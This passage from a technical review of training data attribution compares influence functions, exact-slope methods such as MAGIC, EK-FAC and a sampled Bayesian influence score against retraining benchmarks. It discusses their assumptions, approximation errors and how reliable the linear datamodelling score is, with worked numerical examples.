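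The test questions so far resembled the training data. To test unfamiliar inputs, Samplawski and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model on clean SLAKE scans and added increasing noise to the test scans. They included Laplace-LoRA but no Monte Carlo posterior. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, wrong answers from the trained weights alone still had high confidence, while predictions from Laplace and the other Bayesian methods were much less certain. Temperature scaling, which softens every prediction by the same factor, was competitive here too, though it uses no information about which weights the data leave undetermined. Lower confidence on noisy scans is therefore weak evidence that a posterior has detected unfamiliar inputs.

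Active learning is a more demanding test, because it depends on which examples a model is uncertain about. The model starts with ten labelled examples, and in each round the experimenters label the ten candidates with the highest uncertainty scores and retrain. On a task of matching plots to formulas, every Bayesian method except Laplace had a better NLL than the non-Bayesian methods. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace did worse because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. If so, the Laplace approximation is least reliable when training data are scarce, which is when they found Bayesian methods most useful.

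## Influence functions compared with retraining

The Laplace approximation uses the curvature at the trained weights to estimate uncertainty. Influence functions use the same curvature to address the auditor's question of how the model would behave if training had left out certain documents. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models. In a leave-one-out test, a researcher checks a prediction by removing one example, retraining and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. For neural networks, these tests have led to a long dispute about both the predictions and the tests themselves.

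### Deriving the forecast

Suppose we lower the weight of one training example z by an amount ε, so that the loss becomes

L(w) − εℓ_z(w).

Setting ε = 0 gives the original loss and ε = 1/n removes the example. Let w(ε) be the minimum of the changed loss. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

∇L(w(ε)) − ε∇ℓ_z(w(ε)) = 0.

If the Hessian H is invertible at w₀, the implicit function theorem guarantees that this equation defines a single smooth path w(ε) near ε = 0, starting at w₀. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives

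Hw′(0) − ∇ℓ_z(w₀) = 0, and therefore w′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ_z(w₀).

To forecast the effect of removal, we follow this direction in a straight line for a distance of 1/n and apply the chain rule to the quantity of interest φ:

change in φ ≈ (1/n) ∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_z.

Logistic regression with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, satisfies nearly all of the derivation's assumptions.

| Assumption | Logistic regression with weight decay | Neural network |
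|---|---|---|
| w₀ is a minimum | True after full training | Training usually stops early, so the gradient is not zero |
| H is invertible | True, because the penalty adds curvature in every direction | Valleys give zero eigenvalues and unfinished training can give negative ones |
| The loss has second derivatives | True | ReLU units put kinks in the loss |
| Retraining ends on the path w(ε) | True, because there is only one minimum | Retraining may end at a different minimum |
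| The change is infinitesimal | Nearly true for one example among thousands, but not for a large group | The same |

Damping makes H invertible, but ordinary retraining has no matching penalty for leaving w₀.

### A close match in 2017

Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They avoided inverting the Hessian by solving Hs = ∇φ iteratively, which needs only products of H with vectors. The forecast for each training example is then the dot product of s with that example's gradient, divided by n.

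Koh and Liang's main test used a logistic regression model with 7,840 weights, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They picked a digit that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images whose removal was predicted to change the loss on that digit most, and retrained the model with each one removed in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tests a small convolutional network of 2,616 weights that violated the method's assumptions, because it had not converged after 500,000 steps and its Hessian was not positive definite. With damping of 0.01 added to the Hessian, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images. However, retraining continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps, which keeps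 the new model closer to the old one than a fresh start would.

Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. This loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. Its second derivative is zero on both sides, so the Hessian contains no information about how far an example is from the kink, and the forecasts considerably overestimated the effect of removing an example. Recomputing the forecasts at the same weights with a slightly rounded hinge gave a correlation of 0.95 with retraining.

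For some purposes, ranking training examples by influence is enough, even without an accurate forecast of what retraining would do. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deleting 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients, which was enough to identify the cause of the error.

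### The fragility dispute

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks and found that influence functions can forecast retraining poorly. They began with the Iris dataset of 150 flowers, using a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, the rank correlation between forecasts and retraining was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51, even with damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, which they attributed partly to the largest curvature rising with depth.

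They then tested image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, listed roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
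|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With 40 pairs, two unrelated rankings typically show a correlation of about 0.16, so the lowest values are hard to distinguish from chance. Weight decay did not always raise the correlation. For ResNet18 on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without.

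On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. Training for two more epochs without removing any photographs changed the loss on one of the two test images by 0.68. Basu and colleagues recognised that such drift could hide the effect of removing a single photograph, and suggested removing groups instead.

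Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. But their version was easier in one respect, because they computed gradients for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression, so extra depth is less likely to invalidate the derivation.

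They also criticised the use of rank correlation. It was about 0.85 in two of their examples, but the forecasts followed the true effects, apart from scale, in only one. They also questioned retraining from the trained weights. On MNIST the test loss jumped sharply during this retraining, which suggested that the network was leaving its original minimum. Their larger networks still scored poorly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the re-examination casts doubt on the trend in tiny networks but doesn't show that the forecasts are reliable for large ones.

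### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues had already offered another explanation in 2022, that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures. To measure the five parts of the discrepancy described in the first section, they removed 20 random examples in turn and retrained under a series of objectives. Each objective added one more of the changes that separate retraining from an influence function. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data before and after each change.

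| Model and data | Starting from trained weights | Adding the damping penalty | Removing the effect of longer training | Linear forecast | Approximate solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
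| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The first three numerical columns are target mismatch, and they dominate in every network. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target that includes those three changes, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the setting of the weights that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(w, xᵢ), f(w₀, xᵢ)) − εℓ_z(w) + (δ/2)‖w − w₀‖².

The term Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output y is from the trained network's output y₀:

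Dᵢ(y, y₀) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y₀) − ∇ℓᵢ(y₀)·(y − y₀).

For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. So the first term of the objective keeps the network's predictions as they were, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third is the spring term from earlier sections.

This objective satisfies the assumptions that training violates. At ε = 0 its minimizer is exactly w₀, wherever training stopped. The derivative of Dᵢ with respect to the output is zero there, so the Hessian of the first term is the Gauss–Newton matrix G from the previous section. G has no negative eigenvalues, and the spring term adds δI, which makes the full Hessian invertible. The derivative of the minimizer with respect to ε at ε = 0 is therefore (G + δI)⁻¹∇ℓ_z, the damped influence function that practitioners compute.

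Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates on MNIST with three references. These are the rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

For LeNet, the rank correlation was only 0.52, even though the ordinary correlation was 0.93 and the linear forecast and approximate solution errors were at most 0.001. Errors that are negligible beside the other gaps can still reorder examples whose effects are tiny.

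The influence function is the derivative of this response, so the high correlations in the last column are evidence that the computation works, but not that the influence function predicts retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the response is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But the auditor wants to know how a model trained without the documents would behave, and a network held close to its old predictions may behave differently.

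### Following the training run

Another approach drops the idea of a minimum and asks how the weights at the end of a particular training run depend on ε. For plain gradient descent with step size η, let rₜ be the derivative of the weights at step t with respect to ε. Differentiating the update rule gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η∇ℓ_z(wₜ), starting from r₀ = 0,

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. This is unrolled differentiation, and it does not require the run to converge.

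To see how it relates to influence functions, suppose that the Hessian and the example's gradient g stay constant. Along a direction of curvature μ, the response after T steps is

r_T = g × (1 − (1 − ημ)^T)/μ.

With enough steps, this approaches the influence function's estimate, g/μ. With η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the two agree when μ = 1. When μ = 0.0001, the influence function gives 10,000g, but the response after 10,000 steps is only about 950g. Damping of 1/(ηT) = 0.001 lowers the influence function's estimate to 909g, so a suitable amount of damping can approximate the effect of finite training.

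*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows, without assuming a convex loss, that influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation for long training times. The paper treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models. The target is then how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes, not only the average.

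In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made retrained models disagree much more with one another. On MNIST, the paper's method was used to find examples with a large predicted effect on the variance and a small one on the mean, and retraining confirmed the predictions. An auditor who looks only at average effects could miss a document that strongly affects how often training produces a dangerous model.

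### Solving for the inverse more accurately

Even with the right target, a large network requires an approximate inverse of G + δI. The usual iterative solver has the same form as the recursion above, with G + δI as a fixed matrix and the gradient of φ in place of the example's gradient. Stopping it after K steps of size α therefore acts like extra damping of about 1/(αK). If the steepest curvature is 1,000, α must be below about 0.001. With α at that limit, 5,000 steps add damping of about 0.2, which is 200 times a typical intended value of 0.001. The extra damping suppresses low-curvature directions most.

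Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, speed up the iterative solver with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer factored approximation of the curvature matrix. EK-FAC alone gives a quick but biased answer. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to rescale each of the solver's steps, making them longer in directions where the curvature is low. ASTRA needs hundreds of iterations, while the ordinary solver may need thousands.

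Wang and colleagues evaluated ASTRA with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between forecast and actual outcomes when models are retrained on many random subsets of the data. ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its estimates over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence functions. Wang and colleagues also restricted the solution to directions with different levels of curvature and found that the low-curvature directions were essential for good forecasts, even though a quadratic approximation is least reliable there.

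The conclusion that solver error hardly matters may not hold for large models. Bae and colleagues ran the ordinary solver for 5,000 or 10,000 steps on small networks and compared its error with much larger gaps. Large models require approximations that take less compute, and with these, a more accurate inverse can bring influence estimates considerably closer to the results of retraining.

### Exact slopes

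*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative through the whole training run. It starts with the gradient of φ at the final model parameters and works backwards through the recorded training steps. At each step, it adds up how the weight given to each example in that minibatch affected φ. One backward pass yields the derivative for every training example.

They also fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so that retraining differs from the original run only in the examples removed. This lets them ask about one specific model instead of the average over many runs. The forecast is still linear:

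change in φ ≈ −(sum of the slopes for the removed examples).

MAGIC therefore needs neither a minimum nor an invertible Hessian, but it still assumes a small change. It is a good test of how much of the earlier failure came from the linear approximation itself and how much from a poor estimate of its slope.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9 classifier. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the retraining results, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, whereas the existing methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

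Squaring the CIFAR-10 rank correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the older methods' error came from the slope and how much from nonlinearity. The older forecasts accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in rank and the exact linear forecast for about 92 per cent, which leaves at most 8 per cent for nonlinearity. Most of the older methods' error at this scale of removal therefore came from the slope. The comparison does not separate derivative error from target mismatch, because the older methods predict the average over training runs and the test measures one run. It also uses groups of 500 images, so it does not directly explain the leave-one-out results of 2020.

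The share due to linearity grows with the size of the change. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, computed exact slopes for 500 test examples and retrained 300 times at each removal level:

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| 92-million-weight language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

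For ResNet-9, the exact forecast accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation in rank when 1 per cent of the data is removed, and 61 per cent when 5 per cent is removed. The fine-tuned model shows no such decline. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on 2,048 passages from a fixed starting point changes the model less than training from scratch does, so its response stays closer to linear.

Exact slopes are useful for forecasting only if the training procedure is smooth, so that a small change in the data weights changes the slope only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps before the measured run can be enough to make the procedure smooth, but the forecast then ignores the influence of data in those steps. Computing exact slopes also requires the training states and the data order, so an auditor with only the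 finished model cannot do it.

Each quantity φ takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single φ on CIFAR-10, this was much faster than the older methods, but the computation grows with each additional test example. Chen and colleagues reduce it by measuring weighted combinations of test examples in each pass. With 100 passes for 500 test examples and 1 per cent of the data removed, their method scored 0.45 on ResNet-9 and 0.55 on the language model, about half the scores achieved with the full set of passes. An auditor interested in one behaviour needs only one pass if φ is defined as the average loss over all the relevant answers.

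### Removing groups

An influence function predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the predicted effects of removing each member. Suppose a model estimates the mean of n numbers. Removing k numbers whose own mean differs from the overall mean by d changes the estimate by kd/(n − k), but the influence function predicts kd/n. If the group is a fifth of the data, the prediction is 20 per cent too small. The percentage error is the same for all groups of that size, so the predictions rank them perfectly, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) would be 1.

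The error is worse when the group supplies most of the evidence about some aspect of the model. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 documents affect a weight w. Each of the 10 has loss ½(w − 1)², and weight decay adds 0.0005w² to the mean loss. The curvature is 0.011 and the trained weight is 0.909.

| Documents removed | Forecast weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.833 |
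| 10 | 0.826 | 0 |

The forecast has the right sign in every row, but the forecast change for the whole group is too small by a factor of 11. The Hessian is invertible and the loss is exactly quadratic, so the error comes entirely from extrapolation. Each document's forecast is calculated as if the other nine were still in the training data, limiting how far the weight moves.

The forecast can also rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose 100 documents act with the same curvature on another weight, which has the same weight decay. Ten of these documents form a group, and each of their losses has slope 1 at the trained value. The forecast change from removing this group is 0.099, and the actual change is 0.110. If φ responds equally to both weights, the forecast ranks this group above the first, even though removing the first group actually has eight times the effect.

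Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which group forecasts remained accurate for convex losses, even when the model changed considerably. The example above is also convex, so convexity alone does not guarantee that a forecast has the right size. Bae and colleagues found that as they removed more examples from a neural network's training data, the error of the linear forecast rose sharply, and the results of retraining from random weights diverged further from those of retraining from the trained weights.

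The strong results for exact slopes all come from removing random groups. Removing a random 1 per cent takes about 1 per cent of the documents on each topic and leaves most of the curvature in place. An auditor is more likely to remove every document of one kind, such as suspected poisoned data, and a high score on random subsets is little evidence of accuracy in that case. Epifano and colleagues suggest second-order corrections for groups. In the ten-document example, recomputing the curvature without the group gives 0.001 instead of 0.011, and dividing the same total slope by 0.001 predicts the final weight of zero exactly. In a network, this requires inverting a new curvature matrix for every group, and the result still describes a minimum near the trained weights, which a fresh training run may not reach.

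## Hessian-based and sampled influence scores on the same networks

An auditor who has only the finished model cannot compute exact slopes and must estimate influence from the loss near the trained weights. EK-FAC influence functions do this by inverting an approximate Hessian. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) of Kreer and colleagues uses posterior samples instead. They computed both scores on the same networks and compared the scores with retraining results for two of those networks.

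### Expanding the covariance

The BIF of training example i on a quantity φ is

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where the covariance is taken under the localized posterior. If φ is the loss on a test example, a negative BIF means that giving example i more weight would lower that loss, so the example helps.

To relate this to an influence function, replace the posterior with its Laplace approximation. The displacement u = w − w₀ then has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance S = (tH + γI)⁻¹. Expand both quantities to second order:

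ℓᵢ ≈ constant + gᵢ·u + ½uᵀHᵢu and φ ≈ constant + g_φ·u + ½uᵀH_φu.

Here gᵢ and g_φ are the gradients at w₀, and Hᵢ and H_φ are the Hessians of the example's loss and of φ. The covariance of the two linear terms is g_φᵀSgᵢ. Linear and quadratic terms have zero covariance, because a Gaussian is symmetric. The two quadratic terms contribute a trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Altogether,

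BIF(i, φ) ≈ −g_φᵀSgᵢ − ½ tr(H_φSHᵢS).

Since S = (1/t)(H + δI)⁻¹ with δ = γ/t, the first term is the damped influence function divided by −t. With δ fixed, this term shrinks as 1/t and the trace term shrinks as 1/t². If the Laplace approximation holds, a perfect sampler and a perfectly inverted damped Hessian would therefore rank documents almost identically for large t.

The trace matters most when the gradients vanish. If a network fits a training example so well that gᵢ = 0, the influence function is zero whatever the damping, but the trace can still be positive. The correction at order 1/t² also includes the product of a linear term and a third-order term, and the effect of the posterior's asymmetry, which a Gaussian leaves out. Kreer and colleagues note that the Laplace approximation behind the expansion is invalid for neural networks. The expansion explains why the two scores might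 agree, but it can't establish that they do on a real network.

### What EK-FAC leaves out

EK-FAC replaces H in three steps, each of which adds an error that more data won't remove. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix. It then treats each layer separately, setting all curvature between layers to zero. Finally, it simplifies the block for each layer. If a layer receives the input vector a, and s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the layer's weights consists of all products of an entry of a and an entry of s. The block averages products of these gradients, and the simplification averages the two parts separately:

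E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ].

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation is exact if a and s are independent. With a single weight, suppose a² = 2 and s² = 0 on half the examples, and a² = 0 and s² = 2 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is zero, but the older K-FAC method estimates it as the product of the two averages, which is 1. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of the Kronecker product and remeasures the curvature along each one, which gives the correct value of zero here. In a larger layer the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

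Approximating the Hessian layer by layer can remove its flat directions. At (1, 1), the two-weight network that computes ab has a Hessian whose entries are all 1, so one eigenvalue is zero. Each weight is its own layer, so the block-diagonal approximation is the identity matrix, which has no zero eigenvalue and doubles every influence score. In a chain of N such weights, the scores are N times too large. This factor is the same for every document, so the ranking doesn't change in this example, but in a real network the error varies between documents.

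Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much accuracy is lost at each approximation step. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and compared the forecasts with the results of retraining on 100 random subsets, 50 times per subset. The table shows how much each step contributes to the total loss in accuracy from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network.

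| Step | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix instead of Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| No curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Kronecker eigenvectors, giving EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Uncorrected curvatures, giving K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

After long training, most of EK-FAC's loss of accuracy comes from ignoring curvature between layers. The networks were tiny, so the share from each source of error may differ in larger ones, but a more accurate Hessian generally gave better forecasts. A poor result for EK-FAC therefore doesn't show that the quadratic approximation itself is poor. ASTRA, which corrects much of EK-FAC's error by iteration, would be a fairer test of that approximation, but Kreer and colleagues did not include it.

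### How the retraining score works

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS) used in these tests. Suppose an attribution method gives training example i the score τᵢ for one test example. Its forecast for a model trained on a subset A is the sum of the scores in A:

G(A) = Σ τᵢ, over the examples i in A.

The experimenters retrain on many random subsets A of the same size and record the actual outcome F(A) for each. The LDS is the rank correlation between G(A) and F(A) across the subsets, averaged over test examples. It depends only on order, so a high score gives no evidence about the size of an effect.

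Chance differences between training runs lower the LDS even for perfect forecasts. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this. Let r be the variance between retrainings on one subset divided by the variance between the average outcomes of different subsets. With R retrainings per subset, the expected correlation is the noise-free one multiplied by

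1/√(1 + r/R).

The estimated r was 3.43 for a ResNet-9 classifier on CIFAR-10. At that value, a perfect forecast would score about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and about 0.77 with five. For a small GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, r was 0.39, and a perfect forecast would score 0.85 with one retraining. Low scores on image classifiers can therefore be due mostly to noise in the retraining results used as the reference.

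### ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10

Kreer and colleagues used a ResNet-9 with 1,972,792 weights. They set aside 2,500 CIFAR-10 images for a short warm-up and drew the training subsets from the other 47,500. In each repetition, they retrained from the initial weights 100 times on random subsets and used the losses on all 10,000 test images as the outcomes. They repeated the whole procedure, including retraining and calculating the scores, with five seeds. They also varied the size of the pool from which they drew the subsets.

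The BIF and EK-FAC gave similar scores throughout. The BIF did better when the pool was small, and EK-FAC did slightly better when it was large, though within the margin of error. Both beat plain gradient similarity, which is the inner product g_φ·gᵢ with no Hessian, and TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection before correcting for curvature. TRAK normally averages over several trained models, but here it used only one.

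The BIF's lead on small pools could come from the higher-order terms that EK-FAC lacks, but Kreer and colleagues don't credit those terms because EK-FAC's structural error or some more mundane difference could also explain it. The target was also mismatched for both methods, because the model they analysed had trained for eight epochs and each retrained model for only one, which is at most about 33 minibatches of 1,024 images.

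The scores varied widely between seeds, but within each seed the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity were consistent with one another. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual examples. Retraining noise is a simpler explanation for at least part of the variation. Within a seed, all the methods are scored against the same 100 retrained networks. Random variation in a training run affects the losses on many test images at once, so averaging over 10,000 images does not remove it. The difference between two methods within each seed is therefore more informative than whether their error bars overlap.

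The LDS formula that Kreer and colleagues print correlates forecasts with outcomes across test images within each subset, then averages over subsets. A method could do well on this version by forecasting which test images are hard, even if it gave all training images the same score for any one test image. The standard LDS would give such a method no credit on subsets of equal size. If the paper's code follows the printed formula, the test provides weaker evidence about which training images matter.

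### When the spring decides the score

Even a clean tie between the BIF and EK-FAC would leave open what the BIF had measured. On the quartic loss, a strong enough spring made sampled and Gaussian variances agree by overriding the loss. The same can happen to influence scores. When γ is much larger than t times the largest curvature, S is close to I/γ and the leading term becomes

BIF(i, φ) ≈ −(1/γ) g_φ·gᵢ.

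Apart from a constant, this is gradient similarity. It no longer depends on the curvature of the loss landscape, and it no longer has any advantage over the Hessian in handling degeneracy.

In the leading term, a direction with mean-loss curvature μ has weight 1/(tμ + γ), so the spring outweighs the loss wherever μ is below γ/t. Kreer and colleagues used these settings:

| Network | t | γ | γ/t | Chains × draws |
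|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 15 × 1,000 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 4 × 100 |
| Pythia-14M, Wikipedia text | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 4 × 300 |

For ResNet-9 the threshold is a curvature of 50. EK-FAC ran with a damping of only 10⁻⁸, so according to the quadratic formula the two methods should weight directions very differently. Here are the weights relative to a direction of curvature 50:

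| Curvature μ | Weight in the BIF | Weight in an inverse Hessian with δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 5,000 |

An inverse Hessian weights a direction of curvature 0.01 a hundred times as heavily as a direction of curvature 1, while the BIF weights the two almost equally. If both methods still score similarly on the retraining test, the test probably depends little on low-curvature directions, where the Hessian is least reliable. The similar scores would then be weak evidence about how well either method handles degeneracy.

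A sweep of the sampler's settings fits this reading. Kreer and colleagues varied t from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, which moves the threshold between 0.33 and 1,000. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the LDS stayed stable wherever the sampled losses converged. They present this as robustness, but it also means the score hardly responded to a large change in how the posterior weights curvature.

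All this is an inference from the Gaussian formula, and there are reasons for caution. The BIF beat gradient similarity on ResNet-9, so it was not simply reproducing gradient similarity. A spring of 10,000 holds each weight to a standard deviation of about 0.01, but with nearly two million weights the typical total distance from w₀ is about 14, and small contributions from many directions can add up. Suppose that g_φ·gᵢ is 0.1 and that both losses have curvature 1 along the same 10,000 directions. With γ = 10,000, and ignoring the loss's own pull, the gradient term is 0.00001 and the trace term is 0.00005. The spring must therefore be stronger in a larger network to reach the limit of pure gradient similarity.

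Preconditioning may also alter the calculation. Kreer and colleagues found that RMSProp-SGLD gave better results over a wider range of settings. In theory a preconditioned walk can keep the same target distribution, but practical versions usually omit a correction term, and 100 steps may be too few for the walk to settle in every direction. The direct test compares the BIF with gradient similarity, example by example, as γ falls, but sampling takes longer when γ is smaller. With plain SGLD and the ResNet step size of 0.00001, the influence of the starting point along a flat direction fades in about 20 steps when γ is 10,000 and in about 2,000 when γ is 100.

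### Lemons and oranges

For Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, Kreer and colleagues had no retraining reference and compared the images that each method ranked highest and lowest. In three of four examples, both methods chose the same training image as the most helpful. For a fox terrier, both methods favoured other terriers.

The BIF and EK-FAC sometimes disagreed on the sign of an image's influence. For a photograph of a lemon, the BIF counted images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC gave them the opposite sign. A similar reversal occurred for a sea bird. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions, because training on oranges helps the network to recognise fruit at a coarse resolution but makes it more likely to call a lemon an orange at a finer one.

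Two directions are enough to reproduce the reversal without any higher-order terms. Let one direction improve the recognition of fruit in general, with curvature 10 and a slope of 3 for both images. Let the other separate lemons from oranges, with curvature 0.1 and slopes of 0.5 for the lemon and −0.5 for the orange. The damped influence g_φᵀ(H + δI)⁻¹gᵢ, which is positive when the orange helps, is

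9/(10 + δ) − 0.25/(0.1 + δ).

With δ close to zero this is −1.6, so the orange hurts. At δ = 100, the value of γ/t in the Inception runs, it is +0.08, so the orange helps. If EK-FAC's damping was as small here as in the ResNet test, the two methods could disagree because they estimate different targets, one strongly damped and the other weakly damped. Recomputing EK-FAC with δ = 100 would test this. If the oranges' scores changed sign, the resolution hypothesis would be essentially right, and the sampler would not be needed to explain the disagreement.

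The BIF also scored few images as strongly harmful. Its lowest scores were typically a tenth the magnitude of its highest, while EK-FAC's lowest and highest scores were often similar in magnitude. Kreer and colleagues think a correlation near zero is reasonable for unrelated images, and add that their settings may have been too coarse. The trace term could also contribute. If H_φ and Hᵢ have no negative eigenvalues, as in the Gauss–Newton approximation, the trace cannot be negative, so it can only make a training example look more helpful. Adam and colleagues computed the same kind of loss correlation for 10,000 ImageNet images and found that it grouped them by broad category, such as animals and objects. That agrees with the coarse reading, but it doesn't show how retraining the network without oranges would affect the lemon. When the two scores conflict, an auditor who needs the sign of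 an effect should not rely on either alone.

### Fine-tuning Pythia-14M

In the language-model test, sampled influence scores did clearly worse than Hessian-based ones. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a partly trained checkpoint of Pythia-14M 100 times, each time for one epoch on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. They forecast the losses on 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
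|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's score was the best from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to SGLD sampling still being immature, and they expect better samplers to close it.

As the localization strength γ grows, the exact covariance approaches gradient similarity, which scored nearly twice as high, so an accurate sampler with a large enough γ should reach about 0.2. Something other than the landscape's geometry therefore probably held the score down. Sampling noise may have contributed, since with 1,200 draws each correlation has an error of about 0.03 or more. Normalization may also have contributed, because the scores in this test were correlations, and their limit is the cosine between two gradients, which can rank documents differently from the inner product. The choice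 of weights may matter too, since Kreer and colleagues report sampling only attention weights in their language-model experiments, while the fine-tuning changed every weight. Computing the gradient cosine over the attention weights alone would separate these causes, because a score of about 0.11 would mean the sampler was not the cause.

EK-FAC's forecasts were only slightly better than gradient similarity's, so curvature added little here. That may be specific to short fine-tuning runs. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence scores could find those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. Results varied with the influence method, the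 model size and the construction or fact chosen.

### Cost and later evidence

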